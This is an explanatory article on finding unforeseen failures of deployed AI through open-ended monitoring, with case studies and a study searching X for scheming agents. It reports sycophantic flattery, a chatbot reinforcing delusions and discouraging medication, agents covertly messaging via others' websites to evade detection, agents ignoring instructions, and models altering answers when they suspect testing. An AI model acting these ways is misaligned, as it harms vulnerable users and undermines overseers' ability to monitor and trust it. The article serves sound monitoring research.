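# Finding unforeseen failures of deployed AI systems through open-ended monitoring of complaints and outcomes

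## Why do some AI failures escape every list made in advance?

Post-deployment monitoring means watching an AI system in use to find harm that its makers did not catch beforehand. Most of it works from lists. The operator, the organisation that runs the system for its users, provides a complaint form with a menu of problems. Engineers train classifiers, programs that each flag one kind of bad conversation. Researchers collect accounts of harm and sort them under headings. These methods all depend on somebody having already thought of the problem. An unforeseen failure (an "unknown unknown") is one that nobody had written a category, test or classifier for. Evidence of it may well arrive, but in pieces and under other names, and the people who receive it have no particular reason to connect the pieces.

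Open-ended monitoring, or unstructured monitoring, means looking for unusual patterns in complaints, conversations or outcomes without setting categories in advance.

### The basic terms

An incident is an event in which the use of an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that opened in 2020, uses almost the same definition. Its editors add the word "alleged" because they work mostly from press coverage and can seldom prove what caused the harm (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). A report is one person's account of a bad experience with a system, whether on a complaint form, in a forum, in a lawsuit or elsewhere. (The database uses "report" to mean a news article that supports an incident.) A taxonomy is a fixed list of categories that people or software use to sort incidents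 or reports.

A cluster is a group of similar reports or outcomes that is larger than expected for its time, place or group of users. Estimating what to expect requires a baseline, the number of similar reports that would have come in if nothing new had happened, and a denominator, the number of people or uses from which the reports came. Thirty complaints in a week is a much higher rate among thirty thousand users than among thirty million, and if the number of users doubles, complaints will probably double too even if nothing new has gone wrong. A cluster that deserves investigation is called a signal, but it does not yet prove that there was a failure.

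Incident databases have no proper baseline or denominator, so a cluster of similar entries can mislead. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 incidents added to an incident database between May and July 2026. A noticeable share concerned Kosovo because Atherton had noticed some manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press.

### How fixed categories work in use

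Most of the database's structure comes from two schemes. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, wrote one based on a strict definition of harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, the definition requires an entity that suffered, a harm event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Two annotators independently answered the same questions about every incident: which sector it happened in, whether physical objects were involved, how autonomously the system was running, and on what basis it treated people differently. By CSET's count, they annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, when the work stopped.

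The other scheme comes from the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It has seven broad domains, such as misinformation or malicious use, divided into some two dozen subdomains. Mylius (2025) built a tool, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, that uses a language model to sort incidents into this scheme. The tool first summarises the articles about an incident and picks a domain and subdomain, then separately rates the severity of harm in each of ten categories based on CSET's. Spot checks suggested that about a fifth of incidents got a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Two experts who classified the same ten incidents for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) also differed on severity, with agreement of 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten incidents is a very small sample, but agreement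 this low is a reason to be cautious about charts of AI harms that look precise.

Tests before release also depend on a list made in advance. A developer writes prompts about known dangers, runs them through the new model and counts the bad answers. This can't detect a danger for which nobody wrote prompts. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, without having written prompts to test for flattery.

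### Three ways to lose a new failure

The simplest reason is that the list has no category for the failure. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) compared nine harm taxonomies, and only CSET's had no heading for psychological harm. The ten severity categories that Mylius adopted also lacked one. If a user lost touch with reality after weeks of talking to a chatbot, an analyst could have filled in every category correctly without recording anything about the user's state of mind. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now has thirteen categories, and psychological harm is one of the three additions.

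A new failure can also disappear into a broad category. In June 2025 the AI Incident Database opened an entry on ChatGPT and other chatbots that had reinforced users' delusions, and the software filed it under "Overreliance and unsafe use". That choice is defensible, but the category also covers emotional dependence on a chatbot and misplaced trust in one during a medical emergency, so a rise in its total would not show that delusions were the new problem. The broadest category, "Lack of capability or robustness", covers any system that fails to perform reliably, and a new kind of malfunction would very likely be filed there. According to the AI Incident Database's page *MIT*, it held 253 of the 988 incidents classified at that point, about a quarter.

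Failures can also escape notice when reports of them are scattered across existing categories. Chatbot-fed delusions fit the definitions of overreliance, false or misleading information, exposure to toxic content and lack of robustness well enough. If the sorter has to choose one, as in the 2026 MIT pilot, similar cases can end up in different places. The scattering is worse across collections. The incidents monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, put *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025) under injury or harm to a person's health, a heading that would also cover a car crash. Atherton groups delusions with self-harm and with chatbots that allegedly helped to plan attacks.

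### What lumping and splitting do to the numbers

Suppose that after an update an AI assistant starts telling people it has booked their appointment when it has not, and thirty users complain within a week. The operator's complaint form has a dozen categories, each of which normally receives about 200 complaints a week. These counts vary from week to week even when nothing has changed. If the complaints are independent of one another, each count typically varies by about the square root of its expected value, which here is about 14.

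Some of the thirty users tick "inaccurate answer", others "feature not working", and others "poor service". Each category gains ten complaints, which is less than the normal weekly variation. If all thirty had picked the same category, it would have risen from 200 to 230, roughly twice the normal variation, and a careful analyst might have taken a closer look. Suppose somebody had counted complaints about phantom bookings separately and knew that about one a week was normal.

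| How the operator counts | Expected | Observed | Excess, in units of chance variation | How often chance alone would do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split over three categories | 200 in each | 210 in each | 0.7 | one week in four, for any one category |
| All in one category | 200 | 230 | 2.1 | one week in fifty |
| Counted on their own | 1 | 30 | 29 | practically never |

The middle row is weaker evidence than it looks. With twelve categories on the form, chance alone will raise at least one of them by 30 in about one week out of five, so an operator who investigated every such rise would mostly find no failure. Adding the three split categories together does not help much, because their total varies by about 24 by chance and the excess is still 30. The separate count would have revealed the failure long before the thirtieth complaint, because five complaints in a week when one is expected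 would occur by chance about once in five years.

Every row uses the same thirty complaints as evidence, but the operator counts a different amount of unrelated material along with them.

Rewriting the categories to be narrower or broader reduces one problem but worsens the other. Narrower categories lump fewer different failures together, but they create more ways for reports of a new failure to be split up, and they are harder for users to choose between. Broader categories have the opposite effects. Letting people tick several boxes, or having software score the relevance of every category (which MIT proposes as a next step), would reduce splitting but not lumping. An "other" box is a sensible precaution, but its count fluctuates and combines different failures, as with any broad category, and the box only helps if somebody reads what people wrote in it.

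The last row of the table applies only if the operator already knows which complaints to count together, and for an unforeseen failure nobody does. Open-ended monitoring has to find the grouping first. Among thousands of possible groupings, some will look striking by chance, so a grouping found this way needs stronger evidence than one chosen in advance.

### Labour harms in two incident trackers

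*Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) is the most direct study of how much real taxonomies obscure. It examined whether a policymaker could use two popular incident trackers to find out how AI was affecting workers in the United States.

The OECD monitor at least let users select workers as "affected stakeholders". For January 2023 to August 2024, this returned 600 American incidents, backed by 6,744 news articles. But "workers" was the only labour-related label, and it covered both people whose jobs AI was changing and people employed to build AI. Software had also marked 35% of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25% in the monitor as a whole. In arts and entertainment, the share was 70%. Ledford suspected that press interest explained part of the pattern, since the Hollywood strikes had received heavy news coverage.

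The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents, with their 3,545 articles, and searched the text for seven terms such as "hiring", "firing", "scheduling" and "workplace". The search returned 126 incidents, and after reading them, Ledford kept 57 in which AI had already harmed workers or put their wellbeing at risk at work. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were, and many of the rest were about settlements with consumers. The most productive term, "workplace", found 22 of the 57, so searching for any single term would have missed most of the cases. Whether an incident looked like a labour matter could also depend on which article one opened. Some articles about Amazon's recruiting tool, which ranked women lower, presented the case as a story about sexist data, for example.

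Ledford concluded flatly that the trackers could not support policy on workers. That seems fair for the trackers as they stood in August 2024, but the study has limits. The figure of 57 is a minimum, because the search missed any incident whose articles used none of the seven terms, and deciding what counted as a labour harm took a good deal of judgement. More important here, harm to workers is one of the most widely foreseen AI risks. The study therefore measures how hard it is to find a familiar subject in categories built around other subjects. It does not show that people miss new failures, although these would presumably be even harder to find, since no one would know which terms to search for.

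Having a suitable category did not solve the problem either. The MIT scheme has a subdomain for rising inequality and worse jobs, yet an earlier edition of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* counted no more than three incidents in any year for the whole socioeconomic domain. Labour cases may have been filed under discrimination or robustness instead, or they may never have reached the database. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) points out that incident collections are built around single events, so harm that accumulates over months rarely enters them, and sorting the entries differently cannot add the missing cases.

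### What taxonomies are good for

Categories are still useful, because without them nobody can count incidents. MIT's classification shows fraud, scams and targeted manipulation taking a larger share of reported incidents every year from 2021 to 2025, which a regulator with limited staff would want to know. Categories also allow comparison. Mylius notes that software can re-sort old collections under a new scheme, so that previously incompatible data sets can be read together. Legal duties need categories too, since a duty to report anything odd would be close to unenforceable. The EU's AI Act provides for companies to report "serious" incidents to national authorities, and a company can comply only if it can tell which incidents are serious.

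Most people who write taxonomies know that theirs are incomplete. Abercrombie and colleagues expect that new types of harm "will almost certainly have to be added", and they quote a UN advisory body calling a complete list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand". CSET left room in its framework for categories that users might need later. Li and colleagues give a small example of how a new category gets onto a list. They began with headings from earlier research and read through 499 incidents involving generative AI. Because they were reading the cases as well as sorting them, they found a harm that had no heading in the literature they had reviewed. Machine-made material was swamping places meant for human work, and some magazines closed their submission portals because editors could not keep up. This was open-ended monitoring done by hand, on cases that somebody had already recognised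 as AI incidents.

Open-ended monitoring and monitoring by fixed categories depend on each other. Sorting out the complaints that people already understand leaves fewer to search for strange ones. When a strange pattern turns up, somebody has to write down what belongs to it, compare its frequency with a baseline and, if it holds up, give it its own category. Tracking it then takes little effort. Public-health researchers, who face the same difficulty with new diseases, have built methods that don't use fixed symptom categories, and they meant them to run alongside the existing methods.

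## How have unforeseen failures come to light so far?

As far as the public record shows, open-ended monitoring did not help find any of the four failures below. Users, relatives, a website administrator, journalists and volunteers noticed them, mostly in places that no operator had set up for that purpose. The oldest case concerns cars and the newest concerns AI agents.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

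In spring 2025 about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and most of them talked to the model GPT-4o. OpenAI rolled out an update to it on 24 and 25 April. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI had expected only a subtle change and had not announced the update.

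The first sign came before the release, when some of the experienced staff OpenAI asks to spend time talking to each new model said that this one felt slightly off. They did not call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model and OpenAI compared ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. OpenAI relied on these results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

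OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had no test for it. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.

The A/B test had a less obvious weakness. It relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so it would probably have given good results whether the model had become more helpful or merely more agreeable. Similar ratings had also shaped the model itself. In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward signal built from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It now believes that this and other changes together weakened the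 main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it had decided to intervene. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, OpenAI blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

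Meanwhile, users had been posting examples online. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes complaints that the update was annoying and buggy, and more worrying ones that it had encouraged people to stop taking medication or had endorsed conspiracy theories. Some people noticed worse answers in their own line of work, while others provoked the model for fun and shared the results. According to the paper, enough people posted about the same problem for OpenAI to notice it. OpenAI's account mentions only "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback". The posts may have prompted the rollback or just confirmed what staff could already see.

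OpenAI's first fix came three days after the release, which is fast. It helped that the failure had a clear starting date and that OpenAI still had the old version to restore.

### Delusions and crises after long conversations

Reports of delusions fed by chatbots had no clear starting date, and many came from people other than the user. In late April 2025, during the GPT-4o episode, people on Reddit began to describe partners and relatives who had talked to ChatGPT for weeks and now believed it had revealed spiritual truths to them or chosen them for a mission. Rolling Stone wrote about the threads in early May, and the New York Times published a longer investigation in June. Dai and colleagues point out that many of these crises had been under way for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them.

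The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects consumer complaints, already had a sign of the problem on file. On 13 March 2025 a mother in Utah complained that her son was having a delusional breakdown, and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. Her complaint became public only in October, after the magazine Wired requested the FTC's records on ChatGPT. Wired received about 200 complaints, seven of which alleged delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises. Many of the others were about ordinary consumer matters such as subscriptions. Seven complaints in more than two years would hardly show up in a count, especially among the millions the FTC receives each year about every sort of business. Anyone who read the seven together would have seen the resemblance, but someone first had to pick them out from the rest.

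Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, had already suggested in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. The failure still counts as unforeseen in the sense used here, because by April 2025 OpenAI had not incorporated its research on emotional reliance into its release checks.

OpenAI acknowledged the problem gradually. In June it told reporters that it was trying to understand how ChatGPT might reinforce harmful behaviour. In early August, three months after the first press coverage, it wrote that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In June, Dai and colleagues had seen no reason to expect such a post. OpenAI published its first estimates on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible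 signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so this was roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI also said that, by its own grading, a revised model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in such conversations. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

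None of these figures shows that chatbots cause delusions. OpenAI's estimate is a rate, but it has no baseline for comparison. A few people in every thousand have a psychotic disorder in any given year, so a service with 800 million weekly users would have many users who were ill even if it had no effect on them. Becoming unwell could also lead someone to sleep less and talk to a chatbot more. Relatives who see the illness and the heavier chatbot use together can't easily tell which came first.

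If a transcript shows a chatbot agreeing with a user that he has been chosen to save the world, and adding details, the chatbot has behaved badly, whatever this did to his health. An operator can fix that behaviour without waiting for proof that it caused harm. Since then, families and former users have sued OpenAI, Atherton's roundup of mid-2026 still had a group of incidents that included delusions, and psychiatrists have begun to search patient records. More such cases strengthen the association, but to show causation, researchers would have to compare people who used chatbots heavily with otherwise similar people who did not.

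### Message boards on other people's websites

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for software developers, about 25 years old and nearly abandoned. Researchers counted about ten edits in the previous twenty years, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* (2026). On 11 May 2026, automated accounts began adding thousands of pages. The accounts belonged to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI was testing these agents on timed questions that required web research, and the agents used the wiki to share answers and tips with one another. The German article *Ki-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal* puts the total at around 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names.

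The site normally received one edit every two years, so a simple edit counter would have flagged the activity on the first day. But nobody had a reason to put one on a site that hardly anyone used.

The wiki's administrator was the first outsider to notice the agents' activity. In June the administrator was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400, and restored the front page nine times after agents had replaced it. The administrator saw thousands of strange pages and sensibly took them for spam, which usually fills neglected wikis and is normally just deleted. Only the activity's origin went undetected until late August, although Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, describes the activity itself as undetected until then.

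OpenAI may have found out at about the same time. Researchers later found visits from OpenAI's side in the wiki's records for 21 June. The agents' activity dropped sharply a day later, so the researchers suspect the company stepped in. If so, it did not tell the public. According to *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and did not say in its statement when it had learned of the activity.

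In late August four researchers from the Nightingale collective found the pages. They were searching the internet for signs that agents were using public sites to communicate, and had not received a complaint. They had a suspicion about what to look for but not where to find it. About half of the accounts had names that appeared to refer to OpenAI, and server information linked much of the activity to Microsoft's cloud service. Reuters published the story on 4 September. By the next day OpenAI had confirmed the incident and promised a framework for disclosing similar ones (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). OpenAI acknowledged the agents as its own but did not comment on the details, according to a German wire story, *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*.

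Once people had one example, they found others quickly. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that he and other volunteers traced likely activity to at least 14 sites. Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) and Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) give slightly lower counts. One of the sites was a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki, with close to 30 edits between May and July. Another was a university's public statistics page, where anyone could have seen that agents had requested one campus news article tens of thousands of times.

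Most of these later finds consisted of a handful of posts, many lack independent confirmation, and the volunteers could not link most of the sites to any company. The search also relied on names and phrases from one group of agents, so it would mainly find that group or closely related agents. Agents with different habits could have used other sites without the search detecting them.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, published the results of its own check on 5 October. Its *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes edits that it attributes to OpenAI's agents, almost all of them tests in areas set aside for practice. Some agents had also taken notes in a public note-taking tool, but the foundation found no evidence of coordination. The agents had made millions of automated requests, and hundreds of thousands of queries to a service that searches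 the database Wikidata. This traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the service in May. People could observe the outage almost from the beginning, but the foundation took about five months to publicly identify the agents as a possible cause.

Different normal levels of automated traffic probably explain part of the difference between the two sites. In 2025 the foundation found that bots were responsible for 65% of its most resource-consuming traffic, so heavy automated use that would be obvious on a dormant wiki is ordinary on the foundation's site. The foundation also stresses how much effort it took to work out whose agents were involved.

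The incident collections were the last to record the failure. The OECD's monitor has an entry dated 4 September, the day of the Reuters story. Because it works from news coverage, a monitor of this kind can't give an earlier warning than the press does. The automatic summary in OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) puts the start in May 2023, three years too early, so anyone who used the monitor's dates to measure how long the failure had gone unnoticed would have been badly wrong.

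### Teslas that braked for nothing

Complaints about Tesla cars went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, which has a form for any driver to report a suspected defect, staff to read the reports and the power to demand answers. In May 2021, Tesla began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America without radar, so their driver-assistance software relied on cameras. From late 2021, a growing number of Tesla owners told NHTSA that their cars had braked suddenly at highway speed with nothing in the way, which drivers call phantom braking.

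The Washington Post reported on 2 February 2022 that it had counted 107 of these complaints in three months, compared with 34 in the 22 months before. The monthly rate rose from about 1.5 to about 36. Tesla also had more cars on the road by then, but that increase was far smaller than twentyfold.

Two weeks later NHTSA opened an investigation into an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. It cited 354 complaints in nine months, or about one for every 1,200 cars, and said it knew of no crashes or injuries. By early May the number of complaints had reached 758. Some of this second rise probably came from publicity, because owners who had ignored a sudden stop now knew that a regulator was investigating. The timing suggested that the removal of radar caused the sudden stops, but Tesla was also changing its software during these months, and complaint counts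 can't separate the two effects.

This case fits the definition of an unforeseen failure least well, because NHTSA had already investigated unwanted automatic braking in Nissan cars in 2019 and its complaint form had suitable headings. What was new was how often it happened in these cars, which could be seen only by counting complaints by make and month.

In a smaller episode in October 2021, a Tesla software update caused false collision warnings and unwanted automatic braking in some cars. Drivers reported the problem almost immediately, and Tesla withdrew the update and recalled nearly 12,000 cars within days. As with GPT-4o, the failure had an obvious start and the company could return to an older version. The wider investigation had neither advantage, and by mid-2025, more than three years after it began, NHTSA had announced no recall or defect finding from it.

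### The four cases side by side

| Case | First known sign | Who noticed, and where | Why existing checks missed it | Acknowledgement | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Testers' unease before the release of 24 April 2025 | OpenAI's testers, then users on social media | No test for sycophancy; user ratings favoured agreeable answers | By OpenAI, within about a week of release | First fix after three days, rollback from the fourth |
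| Delusions and crises | Complaint to the FTC, March 2025 | Relatives on Reddit, then journalists | Research on emotional reliance not yet in release checks; reports scattered | By OpenAI, three months after the first press coverage | Revised model by October 2025 |
| Agents' message boards | Flood of wiki pages from 11 May 2026 | The wiki's administrator in June, researchers in late August | The pages looked like spam | By OpenAI, almost four months after the first pages | Activity fell after six weeks, perhaps because OpenAI stepped in |
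| Phantom braking | Rising complaints from late 2021 | Drivers, through the regulator's form; a newspaper counted | The heading existed, but the change lay in one maker's monthly numbers | By the regulator, in February 2022 | Investigation opened; no recall by mid-2025 |

The times in the last two columns are only roughly comparable. A company's blog post and a regulator's decision to investigate are different kinds of acknowledgement, and the delusions have no agreed starting point.

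Even so, the main obstacle was usually the time it took somebody to recognise the signs of a new problem, rather than a lack of evidence. OpenAI's testers had doubts before release, the FTC had the Utah complaint weeks before the Reddit threads, and the wiki's administrator was looking at the agents' messages. In the wiki's case, recognising the problem took someone who already suspected that agents might behave this way.

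How quickly companies acted seems to have depended more on how easily they could undo the failure than on how serious it was. OpenAI reversed the flattery within days. The delusions allegedly did far more damage to people, but the response took months, and there was no single change to reverse. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the small Tesla recall also fits this pattern.

### The failures that nobody has found

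Each of these cases can be studied because somebody found the failure and a journalist or the operator then wrote about it. Failures that nobody has noticed are missing from the sample, and their number can't be determined from it.

The same selection makes detection delays look shorter than they are. Suppose twenty failures begin in the same month. Ten are conspicuous and come to light within a week, and the other ten take three years. A researcher who surveys the known cases after one year will find only the first ten and may conclude that detection works well, although the average delay for all twenty is about a year and a half. The delays in the table are probably too short for the same reason.

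Dai and colleagues, who want a standing system through which the public can report problems with AI, argue that social media will bring out the problems people enjoy sharing. Sycophancy suited social media well because it appeared to affect everybody, whatever they used ChatGPT for, and anyone could quickly produce a funny or alarming example. A failure that affects a small group and doesn't make a good post is much less likely to come to light. One of their hypothetical examples is an AI tool that writes up doctors' appointments and repeatedly makes mistakes when the visit is about pregnancy complications. Few patients would see the notes, and those who found an error would have little reason to think that others had the same one.

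Even if every failure is equally shareable, one that affects more people is more likely to be noticed. Suppose that one in a thousand affected users posts about a problem. A fault that affects all 500 million users of a chatbot would produce 500,000 posts. A fault that affects one user in 100,000 would reach 5,000 people and produce about five posts, perhaps in different languages and on different sites. The second fault could do far more harm to each person and still produce no pattern that an ordinary reader would recognise.

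Dai and colleagues also suggest that the platform made a difference. On Twitter (now X), likes and reposts pushed complaints about sycophancy to the top of many people's timelines at once, which crudely aggregated them. Reddit threads and magazine features told the delusions as individual stories, which put less pressure on OpenAI to treat them as a fault in the system. This is plausible, but they offer it as speculation, and the comparison can't test it because the two problems differed in too many other ways. The most obvious difference, which they also mention, is that a rollback solved the sycophancy, while the delusions were probably a more complicated problem.

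The other two cases limit the argument somewhat. The researchers found DseWiki, which had hardly any readers, by looking for such a site, not because it had gone viral. Tesla's drivers used an official form, and the newspaper started from a count of complaints. People can therefore find failures that nobody is sharing, as long as somebody deliberately searches for them or keeps the complaints in one place. Publicity did later bring in more complaints about braking and more volunteers to search for agents.

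People can also complain only if they can tell that something went wrong. A driver feels the car brake, but a loan applicant whom a bank's algorithm unfairly rejects sees only an ordinary rejection. Studies of how users discover faults don't correct for this. Dai and colleagues note that an earlier study of "everyday algorithm auditing", in which users expose problems through their posts, also used cases that had already attracted wide attention.

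False alarms are missing from the sample as well. People must have investigated many odd patterns in complaints and server logs during the same years that turned out to be nothing, but hardly anyone publishes those cases. Without them, nobody can calculate what fraction of the leads found by watching social media, reading complaints or searching the web for strange accounts are real failures, and an operator can't judge how many staff hours it would take to find each real one.

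## Where would a cluster appear first?

Where a cluster first appears depends on who can notice the failure and where they would mention it. A user who gets a bad answer can flag it in the app. A relative may write to a regulator, a psychiatrist may make a note in a patient's file, and a website owner may see only odd lines in a server log.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the path into a public incident database as a funnel with four filters. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, someone has to recognise it as an AI failure, the story has to reach a person who will report it, and the database has to pick up that report. Because an incident must pass all four filters, differences at each one multiply and can make the collection very lopsided. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a shocking chatbot answer has an 80% chance of passing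 each filter and a quiet error in a benefits office has a 20% chance. About 41% of the shocking answers would reach the database but only 0.16% of the office errors, so if both were equally common, the database would hold about 250 shocking answers for every office error.

Channels closer to the failure have fewer filters, though each covers a narrower range of people.

### Feedback buttons and support tickets

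A thumbs-down can reach the operator within seconds, and the operator can store it with the conversation, the time and the model version. No outside channel provides all three. Support tickets include an explanation, which a thumbs-down lacks, but people mostly write them when they want something back, such as money or a lost account.

Both channels represent only current users who think complaining will help, and users can lose that belief. Replika, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner, had more than 10 million registered users by October 2024. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) studied 800 app-store reviews that complained of sexual advances by the chatbot. In 85 of them, users described safety measures that had not worked, and some had repeatedly downvoted the advances without effect. These users will probably stop downvoting eventually, and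 the operator's count of downvotes will then fall even though the fault remains.

People who like a harmful answer don't use the feedback button to report it, which is partly why the flattering version of GPT-4o passed its tests. People harmed by a system they don't use, such as relatives, job applicants and website owners, have no feedback button.

Even a written complaint often leaves the operator unsure what happened. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) quotes the maker of a glucose meter that works with a phone app. One of its customers refused to troubleshoot with staff, and another never answered their follow-up messages. An operator can avoid part of this difficulty by searching conversations directly, which does not require anyone to complain.

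### Forums

People on a forum write for others in the same situation, so relatives and former users post there as well as current users. A post usually contains a story and often a screenshot. Someone may post an absurd answer within minutes of getting it, but take months to post about a partner who is slowly becoming ill.

For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) downloaded 110,258 posts and 40,243 images, mostly screenshots of chats, from six years of r/replika, the largest Reddit community for Replika users. Software extracted the text from the images and identified the speaker by the text's position, with Replika on the left and the user on the right. After cleaning, 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users remained. The researchers combined their own reading with AI-assisted sorting and found harmful behaviour by the chatbot in 10,371 excerpts (29.3%).

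The six categories were drawn from the material. One of them, relational transgression, covers ways a chatbot can hurt someone who has formed a bond with it. Earlier taxonomies paid little attention to this because researchers had mostly written them for systems that perform tasks.

The 29.3% is not the share of Replika conversations that go wrong, because users chose which moments to post, and they chose the funny, touching and upsetting ones. Members of a fan forum are also unlikely to be typical users, since people who disliked the app and soon deleted it would have had little reason to join.

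### A search of X for scheming agents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has carried out the most ambitious search of social media so far. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for signs of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend. They also counted related behaviour, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction.

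The search covered posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and had four steps:

1. The researchers collected posts that mentioned AI, contained either a word connected with scheming or an expression of shock, surprise or fear, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. This gave 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model rated how likely each post was to concern scheming. Its instructions were to keep borderline cases. It removed 94.6% of the posts and left 183,420, which the paper's summary calls transcripts, although at this step nobody had established that they were credible.
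3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the text and images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant that the post clearly showed suspicious behaviour and that an ordinary error was a less plausible explanation. 895 posts scored at least 5.
4. Software merged posts about the same event, first by similar wording and then by product and type of action within 60 days. The researchers checked 14 viral stories by hand. This left 698 separate incidents.

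Most of the evidence was moderate. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. When the researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts, the model agreed with the consensus of two human experts at 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the experts agreed with each other at 0.70. But the researchers had picked those posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas only 895 of the 183,420 screened posts, about one in 200, qualified. If the model wrongly accepted just one in 400 of the screened posts, those errors would account for about 460 of the 895.

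The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Discussion of the subject also grew, so the researchers compared the increase in incidents with two measures of discussion. Posts that passed the first screening rose from 31,159 to about 53,450, a factor of 1.7, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3. If incidents had grown at the same rate as the screened posts, there would have been about 111 in the last month.

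The comparison makes it unlikely that general chatter explains the whole rise, but it does not show that AI systems became more inclined to scheme. Several companies released more capable agents during these months, and OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents, appeared in November. Calculating a rate of incidents would require the number of tasks people gave to agents, which X does not provide. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also accept that users may have started posting better evidence.

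They list other limits. Many people who write about AI on X work in technology, so coding agents are probably over-represented and health care and education under-represented. Employees often can't share transcripts from work, and screenshots can be fake. When an agent deletes the wrong files, it is hard to tell whether it had a hidden goal or misunderstood an instruction.

The study has a more basic limit as an example of open-ended monitoring, because it looked for a behaviour the researchers had named in advance. The first step was fairly open, since searching for expressions of shock would catch almost any alarming behaviour by an AI system. The second step discarded posts that did not resemble scheming, so it would probably have discarded a run of screenshots showing dangerous advice about medicines. The researchers also asked Claude to score each remaining post separately for "unknown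 unknowns", but they used only the scheming score to select the 698 incidents.

Within its subject, the search found behaviour that earlier research on scheming had not described. Some models in ordinary use wrongly concluded that someone was testing them and adjusted their answers. The AI Incident Database had recorded only a small fraction of the incidents the researchers collected, which suggests that many incidents described in public posts never become news.

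### App reviews

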